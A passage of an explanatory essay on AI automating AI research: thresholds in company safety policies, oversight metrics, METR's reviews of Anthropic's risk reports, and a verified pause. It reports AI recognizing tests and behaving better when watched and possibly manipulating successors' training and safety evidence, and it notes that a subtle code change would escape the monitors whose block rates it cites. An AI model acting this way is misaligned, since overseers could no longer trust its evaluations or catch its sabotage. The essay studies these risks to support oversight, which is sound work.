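An important difference from aspirin is that an AI can sometimes recognize when it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized some tests without saying so, and a model that behaves better in tests than in use could pass all 3,000 tasks. The AI may also have written the design that people no longer understand. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI systems inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Engineers who approve code they cannot explain would struggle to notice such manipulation.

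If AI can redesign itself while people still understand the design, the main danger is that it will make changes faster than people can check them. If it made 1,000 changes a week and five engineers could each check ten a week, 3,800 changes would be unchecked after four weeks, and checking those would take the engineers another 76 weeks.

But managers can solve this problem by making the AI wait and letting it submit only its 50 most promising changes each week, and they would still get much of the benefit. Restoring lost understanding, by contrast, takes research that may fail. This difference is the best reason to prefer that AI become able to redesign itself first. It also helps that AI agents leave detailed records of their work. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human employees.

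The weakness of this argument is that a company may not want to wait. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers could in principle supervise AI contributions closely, but expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can. According to Chan and colleagues, people who stop doing the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. The design might then remain understandable for only a short time after AI becomes able to redesign itself.

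Which order is safer depends on whether the laboratory will limit changes to the number its people can check. If it will, it is probably safer for AI to become able to redesign itself first. If it won't, it is probably safer for people to stop understanding AI designs first, because the AI's need for human ideas slows development even if managers don't want it to.

### Measuring how much oversight people achieve

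Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to supervise, enabling better monitoring tools or reducing errors. It can also widen the gap by producing more work, making that work harder to understand or leaving fewer people to check it. Faster progress also makes the decision to build the next model more consequential, since it could lead to a bigger jump in ability.

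They propose more than a dozen metrics and recommend combining them. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. Other metrics cover how researchers spend their time, what the company permits AI to do, how much of its research spending goes to capital, and how often AI subverts its instructions.

Most of these metrics show how close a laboratory is to AI that can redesign itself. A retrospective review of how well oversight worked comes closest to measuring understanding. If reviewers miss more defects each quarter, they may understand the design less well, or they may just be reading less. Chan and colleagues say that, of the metrics they recommend for tracking oversight, this one would take companies the most effort.

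Anthropic already publishes some measurements of this kind. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and no area had reached AL5. The index therefore tracks progress towards AI that can redesign itself, but a laboratory could reach AL5 in every area without learning whether its engineers still understood the design.

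People see little of this work directly, according to Anthropic's monitoring figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviewed the agents' activity afterward and flagged one or two transcripts per thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers, or roughly one for every five million decisions.

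That may catch an agent that tries to steal data, but it is unlikely to catch the sixty-line change, which looks like ordinary work and causes trouble only after training.

Toner and colleagues write that automation increases risk by reducing people's ability to understand and control AI R&D and by leaving them less time to respond to new capabilities. These risks match the concerns behind the two thresholds fairly well. Their report comes from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for.

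The report recommends giving outsiders better access to signs of automation inside companies, because almost all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures. It also warns that more data may not settle the disagreement. Rapid progress in coding can look like an early warning to someone who expects AI to acquire research taste, but irrelevant to someone who expects taste to remain a bottleneck.

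### Thresholds in company safety policies

Some AI companies publish safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when its AI reaches them. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, AI meets the threshold for automated AI R&D if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference.

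Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had each been tripling every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. The company can also meet the threshold if it expects a doubling that it has not yet observed.

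In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes able to make further improvements, with gains that could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). The April 2025 version set its highest threshold at fully automated AI R&D. One sign would be a superhuman research agent, and another would be OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

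Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

All of these thresholds concern how much AI contributes or how fast progress is, so they give some warning of self-modification. None of them is triggered when engineers can no longer explain their training code. If AI progress continued at its old pace, a company could lose that understanding without crossing any of these thresholds.

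Anthropic plans measures that would help at either threshold. It wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for concerning behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans to study Claude's tendencies regularly, partly with interpretability tools. It recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument for safety at this point, and that analysts consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, but it does not commit to following these recommendations if other companies do not.

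*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this is weaker than Anthropic's earlier policy, which included a commitment to pause. Anthropic says it made the change because the least careful companies will set the pace if careful ones stop while others continue. It still commits to delaying development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

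### Anthropic's announcement of November 10

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the statement with other documents from the same weeks. The technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that the model probably has not met the threshold and does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. Both can be right, because the report describes a model and the statement is a forecast of the company's progress.

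The announcement therefore means only that Anthropic expects progress to reach a pace it considers dangerous, not that Claude can redesign itself. The filing also warns that parts of the work may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". This describes the understanding threshold, but the filing presents it as a risk to investors and gives no test for whether it has been reached.

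An earlier version of the filing, from October 26, said that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. That makes it useful to have a threshold that companies can meet by expecting an acceleration, because benchmark scores measure research that has already finished. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner notes that the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

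Anthropic's current obligations are also unclear. Its policy requires a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. Anthropic named no such model in its announcement, so this rule may not yet apply. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

### METR's reviews and Anthropic's replies

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated R&D in its public risk reports. The first review covered a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic also counted one missing answer, more than 6% of the total, as a "no".

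METR accepted the report's conclusion but not its argument, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Nine months later, Anthropic met its threshold because it expected such an acceleration. METR published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

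The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the figure was so close to two.

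Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought her colleagues' later findings showed that it had by November.

In his reply, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

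These reviews have made Anthropic's claims more credible, because METR saw private data and disagreed in public. But they cover the pace of progress much more closely than people's understanding of the design. A future reviewer could examine both by also giving the engineers the prediction test on recent changes to the training code. Publishing the score without the code would avoid much of the conflict over trade secrets.

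### Improving AI jointly

Weston and Foerster argue that laboratories should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. They propose *co-improvement*, in which people and AI do research together and improve each other's abilities. Laboratories would build benchmarks and training data for the skills a good research partner needs, such as helping to identify problems, designing experiments jointly and explaining results. They expect models to improve quickly at collaboration once companies train them for it, as happened with coding.

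Proponents of co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, believe it would be safer and faster because people would have more chances to steer the research and their skills would complement those of AI. If it worked, people would keep contributing ideas and learning how the design works, which would address both AI that can redesign itself and designs that people cannot understand.

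The claim about safety seems stronger than the claim about speed. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and agents then far outperformed two human researchers. The experiment didn't include a team of people and agents working together, so it doesn't show that people would have slowed the agents down. But if AI does become faster working alone, a laboratory that keeps people involved will work more slowly than it could without them.

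Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal is therefore a way to keep people able to understand the design as AI approaches that ability, but it does not prevent AI from gaining it.

### Conditions for a verified pause

A pause would give people time whichever threshold came first. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

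Verification is the hardest part of an agreement to pause AI development. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it needs have many other legitimate uses. Whoever secretly continues could also take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the inspections and the trust behind them took decades to build. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would mostly change which company is ahead.

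In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

Skeptics doubt Anthropic's motives. Scientific American points out that the company proposed a pause days after confidentially filing to go public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's finances also make a long pause difficult. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure,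 with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. These are reasons to want verification and a trigger set in advance, whatever Anthropic's motives.

The trigger for a pause would have to cover both thresholds. If it depended only on AI that can build its own successor, companies could stop understanding their designs long before the pause began. The conditions for ending the pause should also depend on what went wrong. A laboratory with a backlog of understandable changes could resume once its engineers had checked them, but one whose engineers no longer understood its design would need to show that they could again predict the effects of changes. Nobody can say in advance how long that would take.
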